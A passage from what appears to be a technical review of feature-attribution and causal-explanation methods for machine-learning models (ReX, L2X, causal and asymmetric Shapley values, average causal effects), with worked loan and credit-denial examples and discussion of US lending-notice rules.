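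The ranking uses a quantity called responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if it belongs to none. ReX estimates it as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility according to the combinations that keep the class. If two rectangles are needed together, each gets one half.
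3. Divide the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If two are needed together, leave one uncovered while dividing the other. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four are equally responsible.
4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and combine the results into a score for every pixel.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, uncover the pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the original class returns.

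The paper's formal description of the second step does not match its definition of responsibility. The formal description counts how many other rectangles must be masked before masking a given one changes the class, adds 1, and takes the reciprocal. Two rectangles that are needed together would then get 1 each, and two that each suffice alone would get one half each. The definition gives the reverse, and the paper's worked example follows the definition.

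ReX's last step runs the classifier itself, so the final set of pixels always restores the class on the chosen masked background. The approximations may leave unnecessary pixels in this set, because the starting divisions of the image are random and, by default, ReX pursues only the smallest successful combination at each stage. The search also assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles, which could fail for images designed to deceive the classifier.

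Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools, using the same final step to extract a set of pixels from each tool's ranking. The table gives some of their results for ImageNet photographs. They divided each insertion curve by the classifier's original confidence, so the area under a curve can exceed 1.

| Method | Share of image needed, ResNet-50 | Insertion area, ResNet-50 | Share of image needed, vision transformer | Insertion area, vision transformer |
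|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 47.1% | 0.48 |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on both networks, but it is designed to minimise that number, so the comparison favours it, much as masking tests favoured CXPlain. The claim that ReX outperforms other tools that need only a model's outputs is too broad, because LIME had a larger insertion area on all four datasets with the vision transformer. In another test, the researchers pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the predicted class. With ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch on average, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM.

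ReX did less well on deletion. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its area was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the best method, a gradient-based version of SHAP. Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In a photograph of a starfish, four separate regions were each enough for the class, so the probability stayed high until all four were deleted. This is a fair defence of ReX, which claims only that certain pixels are sufficient. A user who wants to know whether the prediction depends on those pixels still needs a test like deletion.

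An explanation can also fail when more of the image is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a small set of pixels that a network classifies as a ladybug. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changes the class to newt, although the network classifies the whole photograph as a ladybug. They therefore define a stricter explanation, which must keep the class against several backgrounds. An explanation that keeps the class for every possible value of the other pixels provides the kind of guarantee that Létoffé and colleagues use in place of ordinary Shapley values.

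Kelly and Chockler also define a complete explanation, a minimal set that produces the class by itself and whose removal changes the class. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the definitions of both sufficient and complete explanations.

### The output distribution: L2X

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, trains a network to select k features for each input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives its objective as

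maximise I(X_S; Y), where S contains k features chosen for the input X

Y follows the probabilities of the model being explained, so the method doesn't need true labels. For a fixed set S, the information lost by keeping only those features is

I(X; Y) - I(X_S; Y) = average KL( p(Y | X), p(Y | X_S) )

Maximising the information therefore keeps the output distribution as close as possible, on average, to the distribution for the complete input. As with conditional Shapley values, the features left out are unknown, so p(Y | X_S) averages over the values they might have.

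Calculating these averages exactly is impractical for most models, so Chen, Song and colleagues use an approximation. They train a second network to predict the model's output from the selected features, and train the selector to choose features that make this prediction accurate.

This objective measures association, not causal influence. For the model that ignores x2, a selector limited to one feature can therefore get a perfect score by choosing x2.

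*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes another risk of training the two networks together, which is that the selector can learn to "encode predictions" in its choice of features. For example, the selector might reveal the top-left pixel whenever the model predicts a cat and the top-right pixel whenever it predicts a dog. The second network can then recover the prediction from the position of the revealed pixel, even if neither pixel matters to the model. The shape of a mask can mislead ROAR in the same way.

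### Keeping the class or keeping the probability

| Method | What counts as a cause | What the explanation should preserve | Does it use the true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | An edge whose removal increases the loss | The accuracy of the prediction | Yes, to compute the training targets |
| Generative causal explanations | A latent factor that changes the output when set from outside | The resemblance of generated inputs to the data | No |
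| OrphicX | A latent feature that changes the output when set from outside, after adjusting for node attributes | The probabilities of all the classes, and the resemblance of graphs to the data | No |
| ReX | A minimal set of pixels that restores the class of a masked image | The predicted class | No |
| L2X | No causal claim | The probabilities of all the classes, as far as k features allow | No |

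An explanation can preserve a classifier's chosen class without preserving its probability. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a washbasin with a probability of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to keep that class, but with a probability of only 0.04, which can still be the highest among the network's 1,000 classes. The set is a valid explanation under ReX, but it scores 0.56 on DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure, which is the drop in probability and would ideally be zero.

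A larger set of pixels met the stricter definition of a complete explanation. It raised the probability to 0.757, above that of the whole photograph, and without it the network classified the image as a toilet seat. To bring the probability back down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until the explanation covered 82% of the image. The network classified these added pixels alone as a washbasin, but they lowered its confidence when combined with the others. Explaining the probability therefore requires pixels that an explanation of the class can omit. Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed about 4% of an image on average to keep the class and about 53% to match the original probability.

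## Do causal explanations describe the model or the world?

Suppose a loan model receives each applicant's education and income but gives education a weight of zero. If a clerk changes the education entered on the form, the model's output stays the same. But if the applicant had really spent longer in education, she might earn more, and the model would then give her a higher score. The effect of education on the output is therefore zero or positive, depending on what we change. A causal explanation of the model describes what happens when we set an input by hand, while one of the world describes what happens when the real quantity behind the input changes and affects other inputs. Methods described as causal may estimate either effect.

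Both questions concern the model's output. Whether the applicant would actually repay the loan is a separate matter.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. Most methods require a graph without loops, so that no variable indirectly causes itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farm where the time of year affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, and the rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement slippery.

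Suppose half of all days fall in a dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 90% of days and it rains on 10%. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and it rains on 50%. If we see the sprinkler running, the season is probably dry. If we turn the sprinkler on ourselves, we learn nothing about the season. As before, do(...) marks this second case:

P(rain | sprinkler on) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

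P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and leaves everything else alone. In general, if we set the variables in a set S, each remaining variable still follows its own parents:

P(remaining variables | do(x_S)) = Π_{j not in S} P(x_j | parents of j)

Data alone often can't determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Kaddour and colleagues give a second graph in which the slippery pavement causes the rain. It implies the same statistical independencies as the sensible graph, so it fits the observations equally well, and only outside knowledge rules it out.

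### Setting the model's inputs by hand

Janzing and colleagues base their case for the interventional value function on the do-operator. They separate each real quantity, such as the applicant's income, from the number that someone enters into the model. Normally the two are equal. An intervention on the model replaces some of the entered numbers, while the others remain copies of the real quantities. Nothing about the applicant has changed, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution:

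average of f given do(x_S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all the data

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The derivation doesn't require a causal graph of the world, because the input entry for education has no effect on the entry for income, even though education may raise income in real life.

Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical test, repeatedly fitting linear models to smartphone sensor measurements. They took each feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional Shapley values matched these contributions more closely than conditional values did. As with the loan-default model earlier, using a linear model made this result almost inevitable, so the case for interventional values depends on the derivation.

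### Changing the quantity behind the input

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the real-world variables instead. Their value function is

u(S) = average of f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)

where the features outside S respond to the change as the causal graph dictates. They object that interventional values ignore a root cause whose effects all pass through other features.

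The loan model shows the difference. Measure education in years above the average and income in thousands of dollars above the average. Suppose each extra year of education raises income by 5 on average, and the model computes

log-odds of approval = 0.1 × income

An applicant has 4 more years of education than average and earns 30 more, so her log-odds are 3, compared with an average of 0.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Average log-odds, model question | Average log-odds, world question |
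|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 0 | 2 |
| Income | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Only the education row differs. Entering 4 on the form doesn't change the log-odds, but 4 real years of extra education raise the expected income by 20 and the log-odds by 2. For the model question, the Shapley values are 0 for education and 3 for income. For the world question, education adds 2 if we set it first and nothing if we set it after income, so its Shapley value is 1. Income adds 3 if we set it first and 1 if we set it after education, so its value is 2.

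Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average output when the model receives the feature's actual value and the other unset features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to setting the feature. In this example, education's credit of 1 is entirely indirect, and income's credit of 2 is entirely direct.

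Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* that these credits are not causal effects. Raising education from the average to the applicant's level raises the expected log-odds by 2, although education's causal Shapley value is 1. Doing the same with income raises them by 3, although its value is 2. The two effects add up to 5, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 3, so no list of attributions can satisfy completeness and also report both total effects in this case.

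### Using causal order

The Shapley value averages over all orders, including the one where we set income before education. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. We then always set education first, so it gets 2, leaving 1 for income. They call this the distal approach because it favours root causes. The proximate approach puts effects first and gives education 0 and income 3.

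These values still satisfy completeness, linearity and nullity but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues consider symmetry too strict when one feature determines another. If education completely determined income, the two would carry identical information and symmetry would require giving them equal credit, even though a user might reasonably want to credit only the root cause.

They tested the distal approach on a neural network that predicted whether people in a census earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to precede the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it predicted so many of the later features. This calculation needed only a rough causal order, not a full causal graph. But it used the conditional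 value function, so it measured what sex predicts. Prediction and causal effect differ if another variable influences both the supposed cause and the later features.

The next table shows how much this matters by giving the credit for education and then for income under four accounts of why they are correlated. The correlation is equally strong in each.

| Why education and income are correlated | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric (conditional) |
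|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education raises income | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Income pays for education | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Family wealth raises both | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Each raises the other | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The interventional and conditional columns are the same in every row, because neither method uses the causal account. Causal Shapley values change sensibly with the account. If family wealth causes the whole correlation, extra schooling would not raise the applicant's income, and only the conditional methods still give education some credit. Every pair adds up to 3, so an analyst who had chosen the wrong row would not discover the mistake by checking completeness.

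Asymmetric values are also sensitive to causal links with no strength. Heskes and colleagues take a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. For an output of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that one feature precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, although the data and the model are unchanged. The causal values stay at 1/4.

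Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December, both at about 13°C. Interventional values explained the two days almost identically, mainly by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values shared it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the shared credit because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and people tend to explain events by comparing them with what is normal. This argument is about which explanations people find natural, and the researchers leave it to future user studies to confirm. It is not evidence that the interventional values misdescribe how the model uses temperature.

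### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network itself as a causal system. The average causal effect (ACE) of setting input i to a value a is

ACE_i(a) = average of y given do(x_i = a) - baseline_i

where y is one of the network's outputs. The baseline is the same average taken over every value that the input could have, all equally likely unless the user has better information.

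They assume that the inputs do not cause one another, although a hidden common cause may make them correlated. Neighbouring pixels are their example, since someone could paint over one without changing the next. Under this assumption, setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the ACE answers the model question. To avoid running the network on the whole dataset for each value, they approximate the average from the curvature of the network:

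average of y ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk × Cov(x_j, x_k)

μ lists the inputs' average values when x_i is set to a, H_jk is the second derivative of the output with respect to inputs j and k, and Cov is the covariance of those two inputs, which is zero when j or k is i. The first-derivative terms drop out because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The method then fits a polynomial to the results for several values of a, which also shows how the effect changes across the input's range.

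In the spam filter, suppose again that "free" appears in 20% of messages and "winner" in 10%. Setting "free" to 1 gives average log-odds of 2.2, and setting it to 0 gives -0.8. The baseline is halfway between them, at 0.7, so the ACE of "free" being present is 1.5. For "winner" it is 1.0. The interventional Shapley values were higher, at 2.4 and 1.8, because their baseline uses the words' actual frequencies, while the ACE baseline treats presence and absence as equally likely. The ACE is also not designed to satisfy completeness.

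An ACE depends only on the value of its own input, so it is the same for every example with that value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues see this as an advantage. For the function y = ab with a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients attributes 3.5 to a = 3 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100, a difference they call misleading. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so the difference is correct for explaining a particular input. Averaging can also hide an effect completely, as in the model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is present, where both ACEs are zero.

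Inputs do cause one another in some recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and use each output as the next input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed one input to such a network, which predicted the path of an aircraft, and let it generate the later inputs. The indirect effects in that experiment pass through the network's forecasts, so they describe the real aircraft only as accurately as the forecasts do.

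Reddy and colleagues object that for ordinary networks the ACE sets all indirect effects to zero. They add connections between the inputs, such as one from education to income, and train these with the rest of the network. They can then measure the indirect effect of education by holding education at its baseline and setting income to the value it would have had with the applicant's real education. In the loan example, the direct effect of education is 0 and the indirect effect is 2. Because the method trains a new network that includes how the inputs affect each other in the world, it doesn't explain a loan model that a bank already uses.

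### CXPlain and a known causal system

In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) tested CXPlain, which uses Granger's predictive definition of a cause, on a structural causal model (a causal graph with an equation for each variable). In their graph, age affects diet and health, diet affects health, and health affects mobility.

For Hans, an elderly patient with poor mobility, CXPlain ranked age first, diet second and health last, although health is the only direct cause of mobility. The scores also didn't show that ageing reduces mobility and a good diet improves it. For a similar patient, diet ranked first and age second, and for another patient neither seemed important. Zečević and colleagues call these rankings inconsistent because the same mechanisms generated every patient's record.

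Schwab and Karlen, who designed CXPlain, had already ruled out the interpretation this test assumes. They use "causal" only for an input's effect on the model's error, and they wrote that the scores don't indicate a causal relationship between the variables in the real world. They also argued that Granger's two main assumptions, which are usually impossible to verify, hold for a computer program because its inputs always come before its output and, on deterministic hardware, nothing but those inputs affects the result.

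This disclaimer answers the complaint about direct and indirect causes, since a model may rely on age simply because age predicts health. But if the model relied mainly on health, the ranking would be wrong about the model too. Changes in the ranking between patients are weak evidence of a fault, because even if age and diet had separate, additive effects, age would matter most for a very old patient with an average diet, and diet would matter most for a patient of average age who ate badly. The missing signs are a limitation whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the world.

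Zečević and colleagues propose an alternative that follows the causal graph's arrows backward from the variable in question and compares each value with the average. In their example, the resulting explanation is that Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, despite his good diet. This clearly answers a question about the world, but the answer is only as reliable as the graph. When they replaced the true graph with one that an algorithm had learned from the data, the explanation attributed Hans's poor health mostly to his good diet. The algorithm had assumed linear effects, but the real effects were nonlinear.

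### What if the graph is unknown or wrong?

Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. The warning applies to causal explanations of the world, because Janzing and colleagues' derivation for the model makes no such assumptions. Recent methods for explaining the world still need a causal graph, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

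*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAG-SHAP, which takes the causal graph as given and credits its arrows instead of its nodes. Sun and colleagues object that causal Shapley values set a feature without setting the causes that produced it, as when we set the applicant's income to 30 without also setting her education. This objection isn't decisive, because a pay rise could do exactly that. They also object that asymmetric values deny a cause any credit for working together with its effects, as when the credit for one of the two features in the earlier example fell from 1/4 to 0. They present DAG-SHAP as the only method with four desirable properties, but this supports the method only for users who want those properties and have the right graph.

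Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, also require a graph. They fit a simple model that predicts each feature from its parents, then change the path of Integrated Gradients so that when a feature changes, its effects change too. In the loan example, with an average applicant as the baseline, their method gives 2 to education and 1 to income, the same as the distal approach. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the dummy axiom, since a feature that the model being explained never uses can receive credit.

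In their test on artificial data, their attributions came closest to the true causal effects on the model's output. But they gave their own method and causal Shapley values the true equations linking the features, so the test shows what these methods can do when the causal knowledge is right. A test on real cells treated with interferon-beta, an immune signalling protein, was more demanding because only an approximate graph of which genes regulate which was available. The method still ranked the genes driving the response higher than DeepSHAP and ordinary Integrated Gradients did. This is encouraging, although one dataset can't show how wrong a graph can be before the advantage disappears. The test also compares attributions with the genes that drive the response in the cells, so the result depends on whether the model has learned the biology as well as on the explanation.

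Other methods require less information. *Causal Shapley Values* needs only a partial order, in which the user groups features whose order is unknown and states whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence links the features within each group. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. Reddy and colleagues accept a partial graph but count only the indirect effects that pass through its arrows, and they assume that no hidden variable affects several of the others. If unmeasured family wealth raises both education and income, this assumption is false, and the method may attribute some of wealth's effect to education.

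*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from the data using the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from statistical independencies, and then adjusts the attributions for the strength of each causal link. The user doesn't have to draw a graph, but independence tests can't always determine which way an arrow points. With only education and income, for example, they can't show which causes the other. Frye and colleagues note that graph-learning methods vary greatly in performance, which is one reason they designed their own method to work with partial causal knowledge.

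A wrong graph may produce an obviously absurd explanation, as it did for Hans, but an error would be much harder to notice with thousands of unfamiliar genes. An analyst who can't choose between graphs can calculate the attributions under each one. For the loan applicant, education's causal Shapley value is 1 if education raises income and 0 if family wealth explains the correlation. Its interventional value is 0 in both cases.

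## Which target suits which use?

An attribution can correctly describe how a score differs from its baseline and still not answer the user's question. A loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would lower her predicted risk, and a doctor might ask whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the model behaves at inputs close to the current one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at such questions.

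### Why attributions can fail to predict nearby behaviour

The proof applies to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. One feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and compare two models:

model A: F(x) = 0.5x

model B: F(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1.5 - x

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so every method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 0.5. But a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The same happens in models with many features if only one affects the output, because linearity reduces the problem to that feature.

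Suppose a user has a rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its lowest probability of recognising a rising one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches this limit, since it scores 0.5 on each. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple bends outside it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and their attributions do show which way the output will move.

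In the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct, all complete and linear methods give the same attribution for the feature in question, and that attribution doesn't distinguish the models. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they cite it as a reason why attribution methods must disagree.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still be a good guide to the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance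 on images. The tabular results are more relevant to practice, because the image tests changed one pixel at a time and users rarely ask about single pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on nearby inputs. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε, and the model's slope never exceeds L. With n random changes, the probability of detecting such a reaction is at least

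1 - (1 - 2ε / (Lδ))^n

For an output change of 0.01, a feature change of 0.05 and a maximum slope of 1, five runs detect the reaction 92% of the time, and the test never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for tabular data. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction leaves open. SHAP fails even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the original. With continuous features,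 a new input almost never shares one, so a deep enough tree can return anything at the new inputs without changing the SHAP values.

To draw conclusions about other inputs from SHAP or gradients, the user needs to know that the model is fairly simple or smooth. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited, and gradients do if the user knows that the slopes are bounded and change slowly.

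This standard requires certainty, but a user who considers very irregular trees unlikely could still learn something from SHAP values. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research. Their result also doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the model at the original input, because it holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly.

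### Explaining a loan denial

A lender that rejects an application must explain a decision it has already made, which is closer to what an attribution provides. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require the lender to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues examine in a case study, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must not omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

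These duties to give reasons remain in force despite two regulatory changes. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying them to complex algorithms. In 2026 a final rule removed Regulation B's effects test, under which a neutral policy could count as discriminatory because of its results.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors. A ranked list of reasons would not meet the data requirement. The state's rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

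In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo present a procedure for choosing the reasons for a credit denial. They subtract an approved reference profile's log-odds of default from the applicant's, then use Shapley values to divide the difference among groups of closely related features. The features in a group switch from the reference's values to the applicant's together, which avoids implausible combinations. The groups with the largest shares become the reasons.

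In an example with simulated credit-card data, a lender denies any application with a predicted default probability above 25%. The applicant's probability is 29.4%. The reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, has a probability of 1.6%.

| Factor | Contribution to the log-odds of default | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
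| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 0% |

The notice would therefore name a short credit history and too many inquiries, which are requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit record.

Nair and colleagues prefer to explain the score in log-odds because credit models are usually simpler on that scale, but their method also works with probabilities. The law doesn't settle which scale to use, and the choice often makes no difference. The notice contains no numbers, so only the order of the factors matters. If the factors' effects add up in log-odds, both scales give the same order for any single reference profile. If the factors interact, the orders can differ.

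The choice of reference has a larger effect. The cut-off probability of 25% corresponds to log-odds of -1.10, and the applicant's log-odds are -0.88, so the applicant missed the cut-off by 0.22. But the procedure divides the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. Since 93% of that gap lies between the reference and the cut-off, the attribution mostly explains why the applicant is not an excellent risk.

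Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the cut-off suits this setting. The lender has to explain in the notice why it denied the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. One of the official examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But another uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation also permits a more distant reference.

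Even among references near the cut-off, the choice can change the leading reason. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulate an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and is using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The same model gives the late payments as the leading reason when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar payment histories and use 27% of their revolving credit on average. A lender could therefore pick the group that produces the more convenient reason, unless it has to fix the group in advance.

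**Joint effects.** Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

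If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone misses both, as occlusion does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes don't settle how to treat joint effects.

The procedure ranks the factors but doesn't determine how many to list. In Nair and colleagues' example, two factors account for about 96% of the gap, so it is natural to list two reasons. In the example with the joint effect, the scores are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, so there is no obvious cutoff.

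A faithfulness test may not resolve these questions either. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, the procedure always selects the notice that scores best on a version of the faithfulness correlation. That version uses the same reference and Shapley weights as the procedure, so a high score is no evidence that either was the right choice.

A credit denial notice that names rental history could describe the model correctly without revealing whether rental history stands in for a protected characteristic. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

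### Matching the score to the question

Other uses call for other scores, and some don't call for an attribution at all.

| Question | What to examine | What the answer also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which features led to this error? | The loss | The true label |
| Why this class and not a close rival? | The log-odds between the two classes | A choice of rival |
| Would the decision change if this feature changed? | The predicted class | A run of the model on the changed input |
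| What does this feature add to the other evidence? | The log-odds with the feature known and unknown | Accurate probabilities, and the feature's usual values given the others |
| What could the affected person do? | The output after a real-world change | Knowledge of how the features affect one another |

Loss attributions are most useful when a developer doesn't yet know which feature to suspect. If the developer already suspects one, such as a watermark, altering that feature and rerunning the model is more direct.

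A direct test is also the best way to find out whether a decision would change. In Nair and colleagues' example, the applicant's three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01 to the log-odds. In their plots, the effect of inquiries looks close to linear, so one fewer inquiry might have lowered the log-odds by about 0.34. That would have been enough for approval, although inquiries were not the leading reason for the denial.

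Some tools search for a counterfactual, an altered input that the classifier assigns to a different class. If the search finds the closest such input, the user also learns that every closer input keeps the original class. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools rely on approximate searches, which can't guarantee that the result is the closest. For a complex model, the user then learns only the class of the input the search found.

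A credit analyst may instead want to know how much a feature adds to the other evidence of risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this with a conditional weight of evidence. Suppose applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning this applicant's card use raises the probability to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so card use adds log(2.25) = 0.81. If a record lists the same missed payment twice, each entry adds zero because the other already provides the information, though both entries could still raise a model's estimate of the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn against treating this measure as a reason for denial.

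Reasons for a denial can also make poor advice. The leading reason in Nair and colleagues' example was a short credit history, and the applicant can do little but wait for it to lengthen. Other steps change several features at once. Getting another credit card might reduce the share of available credit in use, but applying for it would add an inquiry. Causal Shapley values account for such side effects but don't forecast the result of a particular step. To advise an applicant, it is better to estimate how the step would change the whole record and then run the model on the new record.

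### What should a report of an attribution state?

Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Besides the score and the baseline, they say researchers should define what counts as a feature and disclose any grouping, rescaling or use of absolute values. Researchers should also describe how the method removes features, which path or sampling scheme it follows, which axioms it satisfies, and how large its approximation error is. Finally, they should report a sanity check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

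In one of their two worked examples, they use SHAP's algorithm for trees to explain a boosted-tree model's probability of default, and they describe the calculation as exact. But for most boosted classifiers, that algorithm is exact only for the log-odds. The example also uses 1,000 records from the training data as its baseline, so its attributions explain why an applicant's risk differs from the average, which may not be why the lender denied the loan.

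The checklist is meant to help readers judge whether an attribution suits the user's question, but its ten items don't include the question. Adding it would make the limits of an attribution easier to see. For Nair and colleagues' applicant, a report could give the question as why the predicted risk is higher than that of a strong approved profile. The log-odds of default are -0.88 for the applicant, -4.12 for the profile and -1.10 at the cut-off. Shapley values over five groups of features attribute 1.93 of the gap between the applicant and the profile to credit history and 1.17 to inquiries. The report should add that these figures don't show which change would have led to approval.
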